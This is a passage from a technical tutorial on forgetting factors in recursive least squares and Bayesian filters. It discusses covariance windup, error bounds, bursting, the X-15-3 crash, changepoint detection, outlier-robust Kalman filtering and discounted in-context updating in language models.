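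Multiple forgetting gives each parameter its own λ. This helps if the developer knows in advance which parameters change quickly, but a parameter with a λ below 1 still winds up when data about it stop arriving.

### Forgetting only where new data arrive

Directional forgetting discards information only in directions where the latest input supplies some. A version that Cao and Schwartz published in 2000 uses

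Fₜ = (1 − λ) Pₜ⁻¹xₜxₜᵀPₜ⁻¹ / (xₜᵀPₜ⁻¹xₜ)

For an ordinary question in the windup example, this matrix has only one non-zero entry, the one for the base length. After 1,000 ordinary questions, the variance of the extra length is still 0.01, and the user who wants 250 words raises the estimate of that length by 1.5 words instead of 149.

Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, extend this method to several measurements per step. The algorithm first drops combinations of the inputs whose size is below √ε, because they are too weak to be informative. It then splits the information matrix in two and multiplies by λ only the part that belongs to the directions of the remaining inputs. They prove, without assuming persistent excitation, that no variance exceeds the larger of (1 − λ)/ε and the largest variance at release. Every input to the assistant has length at least 1, so setting ε = 1 drops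 nothing. With λ = 0.99, neither parameter's variance can then exceed 0.01.

Other directional schemes have weaker guarantees. Goel and colleagues' variable-direction forgetting applies λ only along the eigenvectors of P⁻¹ where the input exceeds a threshold. P stayed bounded in their examples without persistent excitation, but their proof of boundedness assumes it. Kulhavý and Kárný's 1984 scheme can fail in the opposite way, because its information matrix may grow without limit even under persistent excitation, as Shin and Lee (2020) note in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*. The gain then vanishes in some directions, and the agent stops learning there, as with plain RLS.

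Lai and Bernstein compared SIFt-RLS with several of these methods on estimating four changing parameters. The inputs were informative mainly about the first two parameters for 400 steps, about the other two for the next 400, and about one combination of parameters for the last 400. Exponential, variable-direction, multiple and the older directional forgetting all suffered windup. With SIFt-RLS, the largest variance stayed close to 1, far below the theorem's bound of 5,000. Multiple forgetting did about as well when Lai and Bernstein specified in advance which directions the inputs would inform.

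The result is probably less favourable to SIFt-RLS than it looks. The uninformative inputs were typically 0.01 in size. SIFt-RLS ignored input combinations smaller than 0.01, but variable-direction forgetting ignored only components below 0.0001, so it usually treated the uninformative inputs as informative. Goel and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for variable-direction forgetting above the noise-to-signal ratio, and a higher value might have reduced the windup.

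Directional forgetting also works as if a parameter stays constant when no data arrive about it. In the same simulation, the fourth parameter fell from 1 to −0.2 during the first 400 steps, when the inputs contained almost no information about it. If technical users' wishes change during the assistant's 1,000 ordinary questions, the assistant remains as sure of the old value as it was at release. It would need more than a hundred technical questions to close nine-tenths of the gap. Exponential forgetting would close the gap almost at once, but a single unusual user would shift the estimate just as quickly.

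### Resetting the uncertainty

Resetting schemes return uncertainty to a level that the developer chooses. In covariance resetting, the agent runs plain RLS until some test, such as a series of large errors, signals a change. It then replaces P with a chosen matrix P∞. If the assistant detects the earlier change from 100 to 300 words immediately and resets P to 1, it closes nine-tenths of the gap in nine answers. The reset lowers the agent's confidence in its estimate but leaves the estimate unchanged. However, a false alarm discards the evidence about every parameter at once.

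Exponential resetting makes the same change gradually:

Pₜ₊₁⁻¹ = λPₜ⁻¹ + (1 − λ)P∞⁻¹ + xₜxₜᵀ

When no data arrive, P approaches P∞ instead of growing without limit. If P∞ has variances of 0.1 in the windup example, the variance of the extra length is just under 0.1 after the 1,000 ordinary questions. The user who wants 250 words then raises the extra length by about 14 words. A developer can interpret P∞ in practical terms, because a variance of 0.1 allows for an error of about 32 words in a neglected parameter.

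Shin and Lee's algorithm adds a constant δ to the information about every parameter at each step. It is equivalent to exponential resetting with P∞ equal to (1 − λ)/δ times the identity matrix, although they present it as a new form of exponential forgetting. With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it gives the same limit of 0.1 on the variance. They prefer it to directional forgetting because directional schemes generally converge more slowly, which matters when a controller depends on fast estimates. Exponential resetting seems the better default for an agent whose neglected parameters may change, if the developer can specify a plausible P∞.

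### Recent variants and their cost

*Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) combines exponential forgetting with a sliding window, so old observations first lose weight and then drop out. With a window of w observations, each step adds the newest observation and subtracts the one from w steps ago, which has weight λʷ (0.13 when λ = 0.99 and w = 200). The combination gives developers a second way to balance speed against accuracy, but it doesn't prevent windup. A window with no technical questions contains no information about the extra length. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) divides the profile of weights into segments.

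Windup also affects newer kinds of model. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) concerns robots that learn a linear model of many non-linear features of their state. Some common features are large only near a particular state and almost zero elsewhere. While the robot is elsewhere, they provide hardly any information, and exponential forgetting makes P grow. The method regulates P to prevent this growth, but this makes P a less reliable measure of the estimate's error. P is somewhat unreliable even under ordinary exponential forgetting. For a fixed target, a single parameter and noise of variance 1, P settles at 0.01 when λ = 0.99, but the actual variance of the estimate is 0.005.

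The table compares the schemes for one measurement per step and n parameters. It shows how computation grows with n and omits time subscripts where every term belongs to the current step.

| Scheme | Forgetting matrix | Prevents windup? | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLS | 0 | Yes, but the gain vanishes | n² |
| Exponential | (1 − λ)P⁻¹ | No | n² |
| Variable-rate | (1 − λₜ)P⁻¹ | No, but can delay it | n² |
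| Multiple | (1 − λᵢ) times each diagonal entry of P⁻¹, and all off-diagonal entries | No | n |
| Directional (Kulhavý and Kárný) | (1 − λ)(1 + 1/(xᵀPx))xxᵀ, with x and P from the previous step | Proof assumes persistent excitation | n² |
| Variable-direction | P⁻¹ − ΛP⁻¹Λ, where Λ scales the informed eigenvectors by √λ | Proof assumes persistent excitation | n³ |
| SIFt-RLS | (1 − λ)P⁻¹xxᵀP⁻¹/(xᵀP⁻¹x) | Yes | n² |
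| Covariance resetting | P⁻¹ − P∞⁻¹ at a reset, otherwise 0 | Yes | n² |
| Exponential resetting | (1 − λ)(P⁻¹ − P∞⁻¹) | Yes | n³ |
| Sliding window with exponential forgetting | (1 − λ)P⁻¹ + λʷxₜ₋wxₜ₋wᵀ | No | n², plus storage for w observations |

Variable-direction forgetting takes more computation because the agent must find the eigenvectors of P⁻¹ at each step. Exponential resetting generally changes the information in every direction, so the agent has to invert a full matrix instead of using plain RLS's shortcut.

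Even RLS's quadratic growth in computation is a drawback with many parameters, as *OLR-WAA* (2025) notes. For the rank-32 adapter, n³ is about 18 quadrillion. Multiple forgetting stores only one number per parameter by discarding what earlier data showed about how the parameters' errors are related. In the earlier two-question example, RLS used an ordinary question to correct the extra length for technical ones. Multiple forgetting would have left that extra length unchanged.

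## When the estimation error stays bounded

A forgetting scheme can keep the gain within bounds and still leave the estimate far from the target. Lai and Bernstein prove two theorems about when the estimate stays close, one for a fixed target with noise-free feedback and one for a moving target with noise. Both apply to any scheme whose update has the form Pₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Pₜ⁻¹ − Fₜ + xₜxₜᵀ.

### A fixed target

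The theorem for a fixed target uses four conditions:

1. Fₜ ⪰ 0. The agent may discard information but may not add any that the data don't support. Covariance resetting meets this condition only if each reset leaves the agent no more certain in any direction.
2. (Pₜ⁻¹ − Fₜ)⁻¹ ⪯ bI for some finite b. Even just after forgetting, no variance exceeds b.
3. Pₜ ⪰ aI for some a > 0. No variance falls below a, so the gain can't vanish.
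4. The inputs are persistently exciting, with window N and lower bound α, and their squared size never exceeds β.

| Conditions met | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | An estimate that starts close enough to the target stays close |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The same, and how close it must start doesn't depend on when it starts |
| 1, 2 and 4 | The error goes to zero from any starting value |
| All four | The error shrinks at least exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on when the agent starts |

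Plain RLS meets the first two conditions automatically, but under persistent excitation its P tends to zero, which violates the third. Its error still goes to zero, but exponential convergence is not guaranteed. Exponential forgetting violates the second condition when excitation stops, because of windup.

The proof tracks V = (θₜ − θ*)ᵀPₜ⁻¹(θₜ − θ*), the squared error weighted by the agent's information. With one parameter, an input of 1 and λ = 0.9, P settles at 0.1, so V is ten times the squared error. Each update multiplies the error by 0.9, which lowers V by 19%. Forgetting accounts for ten of these percentage points and the new data for nine. To prove exponential convergence, Lai and Bernstein count only the decrease that comes from the data.

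### A moving target and noisy feedback

For the other theorem, suppose the target moves by at most δ per step and the measurement noise never exceeds ν. The inputs may also contain noise of size up to η, and the target's own size never exceeds Θ. If all four conditions hold, the distance from the estimate to the target behind the latest feedback eventually stays within

ε = K [δ + b√β (ηΘ + ν)]

K = max(1, 1/√a) · N · (Δ + √(Δ + Δ²))

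Δ = (N / (aα)) (1 + bβ) [1 + (N − 1)(bβ)²/2] − 1

This ε is an ultimate bound, although the agent may take longer to get within it from a distant starting value.

The term ηΘ concerns errors in the inputs, which more data can't average away if they persist. Suppose the assistant records an input of 1 whenever the feedback reflects an input of 1.1. The estimate then settles 10% above the target, so the error grows with the target.

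In the one-parameter example with exact inputs, a = 0.1, b = 1/9 and N = α = β = 1. Then Δ is 10.1 and K is 65.5, so the bound is

65.5 × target speed + 7.3 × noise

The exact worst case is easy to calculate here. The gain g is 0.1, so the lag just after a correction, δ(1 − g)/g, is nine times the target speed. Noise that always adds to this lag contributes its full size, which gives

9 × target speed + noise

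The error, measured against the target after its next step, is 10 × target speed + noise. If the assistant's target rises by one word per answer and ratings are wrong by at most 100 words, the theorem's bound on the error is 793 words, while the exact worst case is 109. The error reaches 109 only if every rating is 100 words too low. Independent ratings with a standard deviation of 100 words would make the estimate fluctuate by only about 23 words.

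Part of the gap arises because the proof ignores forgetting's contribution to the fall in V. It therefore counts each update as removing only 4.6% of the error instead of 10%, which raises the multiplier of target speed from 9 to 20.7. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from converting V back into an ordinary distance, and it depends on the units. If the developers record the parameter in tens of words instead of hundreds, with an input of 0.1, the agent behaves as before, but the multiplier falls from 65.5 to 20.7. The conversion appears to omit a factor of √b. Restoring it gives about 22 × target speed + 2.4 × noise in any units.

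With two parameters the bound is much looser. If ordinary and technical questions alternate and λ is still 0.9, the published formula gives about 3,900 × target speed + 3,300 × noise, while the exact multipliers are at most 9.8 and 2.2. Noise causes the largest error when it makes every ordinary rating too high and every technical rating too low by the same amount. The base length is then wrong by that amount and the extra length by twice as much.

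Lai and Bernstein note that analyzing a single scheme could give tighter bounds. Their theorem shows that the error stays bounded and which quantities matter, but a developer who needs a usable number should calculate it for their own algorithm and data.

### How much excitation is enough

When the target is fixed, convergence requires less than persistent excitation. Plain RLS needs a continuing supply of information partly because it always penalizes moving away from the released estimate. Suppose the released value and P₀ are both 1, and a single exact observation shows that the target is 3. The estimate moves to 2 and stays there if no more data arrive. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation* (2025) proves that letting this penalty fade to zero removes the need for persistent excitation. If the penalty reaches zero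 in finite time, the error does too.

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) uses a running summary of past data, which gives a bound on the estimation error once the data have been informative about every direction in parameter space. The bound remains valid even if later data are uninformative, because the error in this design never grows. But if the true parameters change, the old data describe their earlier values, and no summary of those data can replace new information.

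For a moving target, the strength of the excitation matters too. With a constant input x in place of 1, the exact worst case in the one-parameter example is

9 × target speed + noise / |x|

An input of 0.01 still satisfies persistent excitation, but it multiplies the noise by 100.

### A burst in one parameter

Suppose the assistant knows the right base length and estimates only the extra length for technical questions. The input x scores how technical a question is, from 0 to 1. The target is 1, which means a fully technical question needs 100 extra words. The assistant uses RLS with λ = 0.9 and has answered fully technical questions for a long time, so its estimate is also 1.

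Then every question has a score of 0.01, and the feedback becomes biased by five words, so users who need one extra word ask for six. The parameter value that fits this feedback is 0.06/0.01 = 6. The estimate is 1.09 after 50 answers, 4.95 after 100 and 5.99 after 150. The prediction error never exceeds five words during this period, so nothing appears to be wrong.

When the next fully technical question arrives, the assistant adds 600 words instead of 100. This is a burst, a short episode of large error after the estimate has drifted unnoticed for a long time. RLS corrects almost all of the error at once because its gain has grown to nearly 1. LMS with a step size of 0.2 would drift much more slowly, taking about 35,000 answers to get halfway to 6, but it would need several technical questions to recover.

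A smaller bias doesn't always cause a smaller burst. With a bias of half a word and scores of 0.001, the estimate still drifts to 6.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that a wide class of estimators has this problem. If an estimate depends only on past data and converges to a fixed target whenever exciting, noise-free data fit that target, then an arbitrarily small disturbance can drive the estimate to any chosen value θ₀.

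The proof is short. Choose exciting inputs so small that xₜᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) never exceeds the permitted disturbance, and let the disturbance equal that product. The feedback is then

yₜ = xₜᵀθ* + xₜᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) = xₜᵀθ₀

A noise-free system with target θ₀ would produce exactly these data, so any estimator that converges to the true target on noise-free data must converge to θ₀.

The disturbance in the proof has to follow the inputs precisely, which random noise would rarely do for long. But a constant bias was enough in the one-parameter example, and users' ratings could easily have such a bias.

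Tsakalis also considers estimators that move at a finite speed and stay within a known convex, bounded set containing the target. Here the disturbance can't drive the estimate outside the set, but it can produce bursts that recur for ever. In the worst case the prediction error keeps returning to

largest input × greatest distance from the target to any point of the set + disturbance

If the allowed range for the assistant's extra length is 0 to 3, this is 1 × 2 + 0.05, or 205 words. Reducing the disturbance can lower that by at most five words.

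Slow changes in the target can cause bursts even without a disturbance. In this proof, informative data first bring the estimate close to a target at one side of the set. The inputs then fall to zero while the target moves slowly to the other side. The prediction error is zero during the move, so the estimate does not change. When a large input then arrives in the right direction, it reveals an error as large as the width of the set, or 300 words for the assistant. This can happen however slowly the target moves, because the inputs can stay at zero until the move is complete. No estimator could do much about this, since the data contain no information about the change.

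### Projection, leakage and dead zones

Engineers use three common safeguards against drift. Each limits some kinds of error at the cost of making others worse.

Projection moves the estimate back to the nearest point of an allowed set after each update. If the set is convex and contains the target, projection never increases the estimate's distance to the target. Whatever the feedback, the estimate can't move farther from its released value than the farthest point of the set. The developer has to choose the set in advance, and a smaller set keeps bursts smaller but is more likely to exclude a target that moves.

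Leakage pulls the estimate constantly towards a fixed anchor θₐ, often the released value. For one parameter, LMS with leakage is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + μ [xₜ(yₜ − xₜθₜ) − σ(θₜ − θₐ)]

where σ is the strength of the leakage. If the target equals the anchor and the disturbance never exceeds d, an estimate that starts at the anchor stays within d/(2√σ) of it, whatever the inputs, provided that μ(σ + xₜ²) is at most 1. With σ = 0.1 and a bias of five words, the limit is about eight words.

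The pull toward the anchor θₐ permanently biases the estimate when the target θ* is elsewhere. At an input of 1, the estimate θ settles where θ* − θ = σ(θ − θₐ), so it falls short of the target by σ/(1 + σ) of the distance between target and anchor. For σ = 0.1, this is about 9%. If users want 300 extra words and the anchor is 100, the estimate settles at about 282.

Leakage can also cause bursts. Suppose technical questions stop. With μ = 0.2, each answer moves the estimate 2% of the remaining distance back to the anchor, so half of the learned change is gone after 34 answers. After a long enough break, the agent answers the next technical question with 200 words too few, even though neither the users nor the quality of their feedback has changed. Hsu and Costa described bursting in continuous-time adaptive systems with leakage in 1987.

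A dead zone stops all updates while the prediction error is below a threshold. When the error exceeds the threshold, the agent corrects only the excess. If the target is fixed and the threshold is larger than any possible disturbance, an error above the threshold must come partly from the estimate. A suitably small correction then moves the estimate closer to the target. Tsakalis notes that the prediction error eventually stays within the threshold and that the estimate converges.

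A dead zone requires a known limit on the disturbance and leaves errors below the threshold uncorrected. If individual ratings can be wrong by 300 words, the threshold has to be higher than that, and the assistant would ignore many errors that averaging could have corrected. Tsakalis proves that dead zones lose their guarantee when the target can move, because the agent may ignore the small errors that would have revealed the movement.

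For each of these safeguards, the table gives the assistant's error, in words, on the next fully technical question once the estimate has settled. In the first two cases, the questions have a score of 0.01 and the estimate starts at 1. In the last case, the assistant learns a target of 3 from exact feedback on fully technical questions, then gets no technical questions for a long time.

| Safeguard | Feedback biased by five words, target stays at 1 | Exact feedback, target moves from 1 to 6 | Target of 3, then a long break |
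|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection onto the range 0 to 3 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Leakage of 0.1 towards 1 | Less than 1 | 500 | 200 |
| Dead zone of six words | 0 | 500 | 6 |

The first two cases produce the same feedback, six extra words at a score of 0.01, so the safeguards that work best against the bias fail when the target really moves. As with the capped estimate earlier, outside evidence would show which case applies, and so would some informative questions, such as an occasional fully technical one. For control systems, Tsakalis similarly suggests injecting a test signal strong enough to identify the parameters but small enough not to disrupt the machine.

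### Narrowing the allowed set

Another approach is to learn the allowed set from the data. If the noise stays within a known limit ν, each observation rules out every parameter value θ for which |yₜ − xₜᵀθ| exceeds ν. Set-membership estimation keeps track of the remaining values. The exact set becomes complicated as observations accumulate, so Tsakalis encloses it in an ellipsoid and projects the estimate from an ordinary gradient method onto the ellipsoid.

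He compared the safeguards in a simulation of a simple machine under adaptive control. Each cycle had 85 time units of weak inputs with a disturbance, followed by 15 units of strong inputs without one. With projection onto a fixed set, the estimate repeatedly drifted to values that made the machine unstable, and a large burst followed each time the strong inputs began. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller, but the error during strong inputs was close to 2, compared with about 0.2 for set-membership estimation alone. With projection onto the shrinking set, the first burst was as bad as with a fixed set, but that burst ruled out the destabilizing values, so later bursts were small. The error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent.

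This advantage depends on a fixed target and a correct noise limit. If the noise exceeds the limit, the agent may rule out the true value, and eventually no value may fit all the data. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) extends set-based estimation to changing parameters by adding exponential forgetting, but it also assumes a known noise limit. For a moving target, the set has to grow to allow for each possible step. It would therefore widen again in directions where no data arrive, and large bursts would again be possible.

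### Stability without excitation

An agent that controls a machine doesn't always need accurate parameters. It may be enough for the machine's behaviour to stay bounded, and some guarantees of this require no excitation.

*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (Miller, 2017) studies a machine with unknown linear dynamics. The controller estimates the machine's parameters by normalised LMS, with a step size of 1 and no constant added to the denominator. After each update, it projects the estimate onto a convex, bounded set and chooses its next action as if the estimate were correct. The set must contain the true parameters, and every parameter value in it must describe a machine that the controller could stabilise.

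Let φₖ be the list of the machine's recent outputs and control inputs at step k. Miller proves that

‖φₖ‖ ≤ cρᵏ‖φ₀‖ + c Σ ρᵏ⁻¹⁻ʲ (|rⱼ| + |dⱼ|)

where the sum runs over the steps j before k, c is a constant, ρ is a number below 1, r comes from the signal the machine should follow, and d is the disturbance. The effect of the starting state therefore dies out exponentially, and so does the effect of each past disturbance.

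This works because a wrong estimate that makes the machine unstable produces large, informative signals, which correct the estimate before they can grow for long. Miller shows that, without disturbances, the squared prediction errors, each divided by the squared size of φ, add up to at most eight times the squared size of the largest parameter list in the set. Prediction errors that are large relative to the signals can therefore occur only a limited number of times. The usual constant in the denominator would interfere with this by making corrections weak when the signals are small.

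Miller's theorem is compatible with Tsakalis's results because it bounds the signals, not the parameter error. The constant c may be large and the bound grows with the signal r, so bursts proportional to r are still possible. The theorem also depends on the machine reacting to the controller's mistakes. In the one-parameter example, a poor estimate of the extra length doesn't make users ask more technical questions, so drift can go uncorrected indefinitely.

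### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the X-15-3 went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 feet and about five times the speed of sound. It broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

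The MH-96, the adaptive controller on the X-15-3, adjusted its gain, which set how strongly it corrected errors in the aircraft's rotation. The aim was to keep the gain as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. The controller lowered the gain when its output oscillated too strongly at around half a cycle per second, and raised it otherwise. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two X-15s or higher, but there was no proof that the controller was stable.

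In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance during the climb as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and went into a spin, much as the real one had. The adaptive gain also oscillated persistently, which prevented recovery from the dive. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin before the final dive.

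They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It applies leakage to its parameters only when their overall size exceeds a set limit, so the leakage causes no bias below that limit. With the same failure, the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), again examines what might have happened with a controller that has a stability analysis.

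One simulated failure, whose size the researchers had to assume, is too little evidence for the 2008 work's claim that a modern controller would have completed all of the X-15's flights safely. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96, accounted for the limits of the control surfaces and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath, so the comparison can't show how much the bounded parameters contributed.

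In the reconstruction, the aircraft changed suddenly and the controller couldn't adapt, so the crash doesn't seem to have been a burst of the kind Tsakalis describes. An ultimate bound would offer limited protection in such a case because it applies only after the agent has had time to recover, which an aircraft in a dive may not have.

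## Discounted beliefs, in Bayesian filters and in language models

Recursive least squares describes an agent's uncertainty with a covariance matrix. A Bayesian filter keeps a whole probability distribution over the possible values of the target, so it can also handle quantities such as a success rate, which has to lie between 0 and 1. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ (probability of the latest observation if θ is the target) × (old belief in θ)

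The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. At the next step, the new belief replaces the old one. With Gaussian beliefs and a linear model, this recursion is the Kalman filter.

Suppose the answer-length assistant can also call a search tool, and it estimates how often a search succeeds. If it starts by treating every success rate θ as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures its belief in θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, and it predicts that the next search will succeed with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Every search counts equally, however old it is, as in plain RLS.

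### Discounting a success rate

Discounting raises the old belief to the power λ, the forgetting factor, before adding the new evidence:

new belief in θ ∝ (probability of the latest observation if θ is the target) × (old belief in θ)^λ

Raising the old belief to the power λ flattens it. With λ = 0.95, a value that was 100 times as probable as another becomes only 79 times as probable. For a Gaussian belief, this divides the variance by λ, which is exponential forgetting again. For the success rate, it multiplies both s and f by λ.

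Suppose 80 of the first 100 searches succeed, and then the tool changes so that only 20% do. After k more searches, the undiscounted success rate is about

(80 + 0.2k) / (100 + k)

which takes 100 more searches to fall to 50%. If the tool had worked well for 1,000 searches, it would take 1,000 more. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the old searches halves about every 13.5 steps, so the estimate reaches 50% after 14 searches, however long the good period lasted.

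However, discounting limits the memory to 20 searches, so even while the true success rate stays at 80%, the discounted rate keeps varying around it by about 6 percentage points. The undiscounted rate varies by 4 points after 100 searches and by 0.4 after 10,000.

The starting belief also matters more under discounting. The flat belief has the weight of two observations, one success and one failure, and the power does not reduce it. With a memory of 20 searches, this permanently lowers the estimate from 80% to 77%. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses a slightly different rule that discounts the starting belief too, which removes this effect.

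But that rule can cause windup. If the agent keeps forgetting for 100 steps without any searches, its estimate is still 80% but rests on only about a tenth of an observation. One failed search then lowers the estimate to 8%. Under the power rule, the belief becomes almost flat during the break, the estimate returns to 52%, and a failure lowers it to 35%. A flat belief is a natural limit for a quantity between 0 and 1, but a Gaussian belief about answer length has no such limit.

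### Inferring when to start afresh

Discounting reduces the weight of old observations at the same rate in stable periods as after a change. The alternative is to infer from the data when a change happened and use only the observations since then.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by keeping a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. They assume that a change occurs at each step with a known probability h, which may depend on the run length, and that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated. After each observation, the agent does the following:

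1. For every run length, it calculates how probable the observation was, using only the data in that run.
2. It multiplies the probability of that run length by the result.
3. It passes a fraction 1 − h of this product to a run that is one step longer, and the remaining fraction h to a new run of length zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The agent averages the predictions for all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of that run length, so it never has to decide outright that a change has occurred.

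In the search example, suppose h is 1/250, and the failures before the change and the successes after it are evenly spaced. The estimate falls below 50% after seven searches, about half as many as with λ = 0.95. After ten, it is about 40%, compared with 58% for the discounted estimate. Between changes, most of the probability stays on long runs, so the estimate is also less noisy.

This speed depends on the size of the change. After the fall to 20%, each search multiplies the odds of a 20% rate against an 80% rate by 2.3 on average, so seven searches are enough to outweigh initial odds of 249 to 1 against a change at a given step. If the rate had fallen only to 75%, each search would multiply the odds by 1.007, and the agent would need hundreds of searches to detect the change. Discounting closes half the gap in 14 searches in either case, although a gap of 5 points would be hard to distinguish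 from the noise in the estimate.

Changepoint detection also suits gradual drift less well, because it assumes that nothing changes within a run. Under such drift, the agent either averages over a period in which the target moved or starts a new run and discards data that were still useful.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily returns on the Dow Jones index, and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the inferred run length dropped to zero where the average reading changed abruptly, and the predicted uncertainty rose just afterwards. Adams and MacKay judged the results from plots and did not measure prediction error, so the examples don't show how much the method improves on a well-chosen forgetting factor.

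The exact algorithm needs more memory and computation at every step because each observation adds one more possible run length to store (*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, 2013). Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average memory and computation per step are then constant, on the order of the expected run length, though the worst case still grows with the data.

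### Limiting the influence of one observation

Both methods treat a surprising observation as possible evidence of change, but the observation may be wrong. If a user of the assistant mistypes a preferred length as 10,000 words, the Kalman filter from earlier, with a gain of 0.095, raises its estimate from 100 words to about 1,040.

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prevent this by giving surprising observations less weight. In one version of their filter, the weight is

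w = 1 / (1 + e²/c²)

where e is the prediction error and c is a threshold that the developer chooses. The agent divides the assumed noise variance r by w and then makes an ordinary Kalman update. Since w depends only on the latest observation and its prediction, the calculation takes about as long as before. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* presents the same filter as one case of generalised Bayesian updating, in which a loss function replaces the probability of the observation.

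If S is the variance just before the observation, the estimate moves by

S e / (S + r + r e²/c²)

This is close to the usual correction for small errors, but it shrinks towards zero for very large ones. With the earlier values of S = 0.105 and r = 1, and a threshold of c = 2, no single rating can move the estimate by more than about 10 words. The mistyped 10,000 moves it by less than half a word.

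Duran-Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They measure an outlier's influence by how much the beliefs with and without it differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the ordinary Kalman filter, this influence grows without limit as the outlier grows. The influence stays bounded if the weight is bounded and falls fast enough as the observation grows, as it does for the formula above.

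In 500 simulated trials of tracking an object in a plane, with either heavy-tailed noise or 5% of readings centred on twice the true position, the weighted filters took no longer than the Kalman filter. Two older robust filters took between 1.2 and 5.3 times as long. On small neural networks learning from data with 10% of the labels corrupted, only the weighted filters were both faster and more accurate than online gradient descent.

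The limit applies to each observation separately. A user who always asks for 210 words more than the current estimate can still raise the estimate by at least 10 words each time, so 100 such ratings would add at least 1,000 words. A robust filter therefore protects against occasional errors but not persistent bias.

The weighting also slows the response to real change. If every user suddenly wants 1,000 words instead of 100, the weighted filter needs 56 answers to close nine-tenths of the gap, compared with about 23 for the ordinary Kalman filter. The weighted filter is slower because the new ratings look like outliers at first, but it eventually adapts because its uncertainty grows while it gives them little weight. Another version in the same paper ignores any observation whose error exceeds a fixed threshold. If that threshold is 500 words, the agent ignores all the new ratings and never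 adapts. Duran-Martin and colleagues list sudden jumps in the target among the cases their method does not cover.

The filter in *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) responds to surprise in the opposite way. It helps to choose practice problems for a language model during reinforcement learning by estimating how much the model can learn from each problem, which changes as the model improves. If a new observation is s standard deviations from the old belief, the filter multiplies the weight of the old belief by exp(−s²). For example, if the old belief has the weight of 20 observations, an observation half a standard deviation away moves the estimate 6% of the way to the new value, while one that is two standard deviations away moves it 73%.

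The better response depends on whether large surprises usually come from faulty observations or from real changes. Identifying the cause of a particular surprise requires later observations, and the next few are usually enough. Changepoint detection uses these later observations, so a lone outlier raises the probability of a new run only briefly.

### How language models update within a conversation

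A language model can adapt to examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the context contains a series of coin flips, the model's probabilities for heads and tails on the next flip act as its belief about the coin. Researchers can compare these probabilities with a Bayesian filter's predictions at each step.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* made this comparison over 100 flips. The models' predictions broadly followed Bayesian updating, but a slightly discounted filter fitted them better than an undiscounted one. The best forgetting factor varied notably between models.

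Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested what happens when the target changes. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on two tasks of 100 observations each. At step 51, a biased die began to favour a different face in one task, and the mean of a series of random numbers changed from 2 to −2 in the other. For each model and task, they found the forgetting factor whose filter came closest to the model's predictions, measured by total KL divergence over all steps.

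Every fitted discount factor was below 1, and instruction-tuned models discounted old evidence more strongly than base models. Zhang and colleagues split the error into the model's divergence from its fitted filter and that filter's divergence from the truth. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total. They conclude that the models do discounted updating competently and that their errors come mostly from the limits of discounting.

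The 13% figure is less impressive than it may seem, because any discounted filter is badly wrong just after the change. This makes the total large, so even a sizeable departure from the filter can be a small share of it. The share is also only a rough guide, since KL divergences don't generally add up in this way.

A fitted factor below 1 doesn't show that a model discounts at a constant rate. Both tasks contain a large change halfway through, so almost any learner that recovers from it, including one that detects the change and starts afresh, will fit a discounted filter better than an undiscounted one. Zhang and colleagues did not fit a changepoint filter for comparison. In one model, they found that the internal states before and after the change formed two almost perfectly separate clusters, which seems at least as compatible with changepoint detection as with steady discounting. Tests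 with no change, small changes or several changes would help distinguish the two.

The cause of the discounting is also unclear. On the die task, Llama-3.1-8B departed less from the fitted filter when it attended more to past observations (correlation −0.85). Zhang and colleagues describe attention as the main influence on the quality of updating in one place and as decoupled from it in another. Attention and departure from the filter could both change as the history gets longer, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

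These results come from models with two to eight billion parameters, far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, and from two toy tasks with one change at a known step. They make it plausible that language models give recent evidence more weight, but they do not provide a forgetting factor that a developer could use to predict how an assistant will treat a user's corrections over a long conversation.

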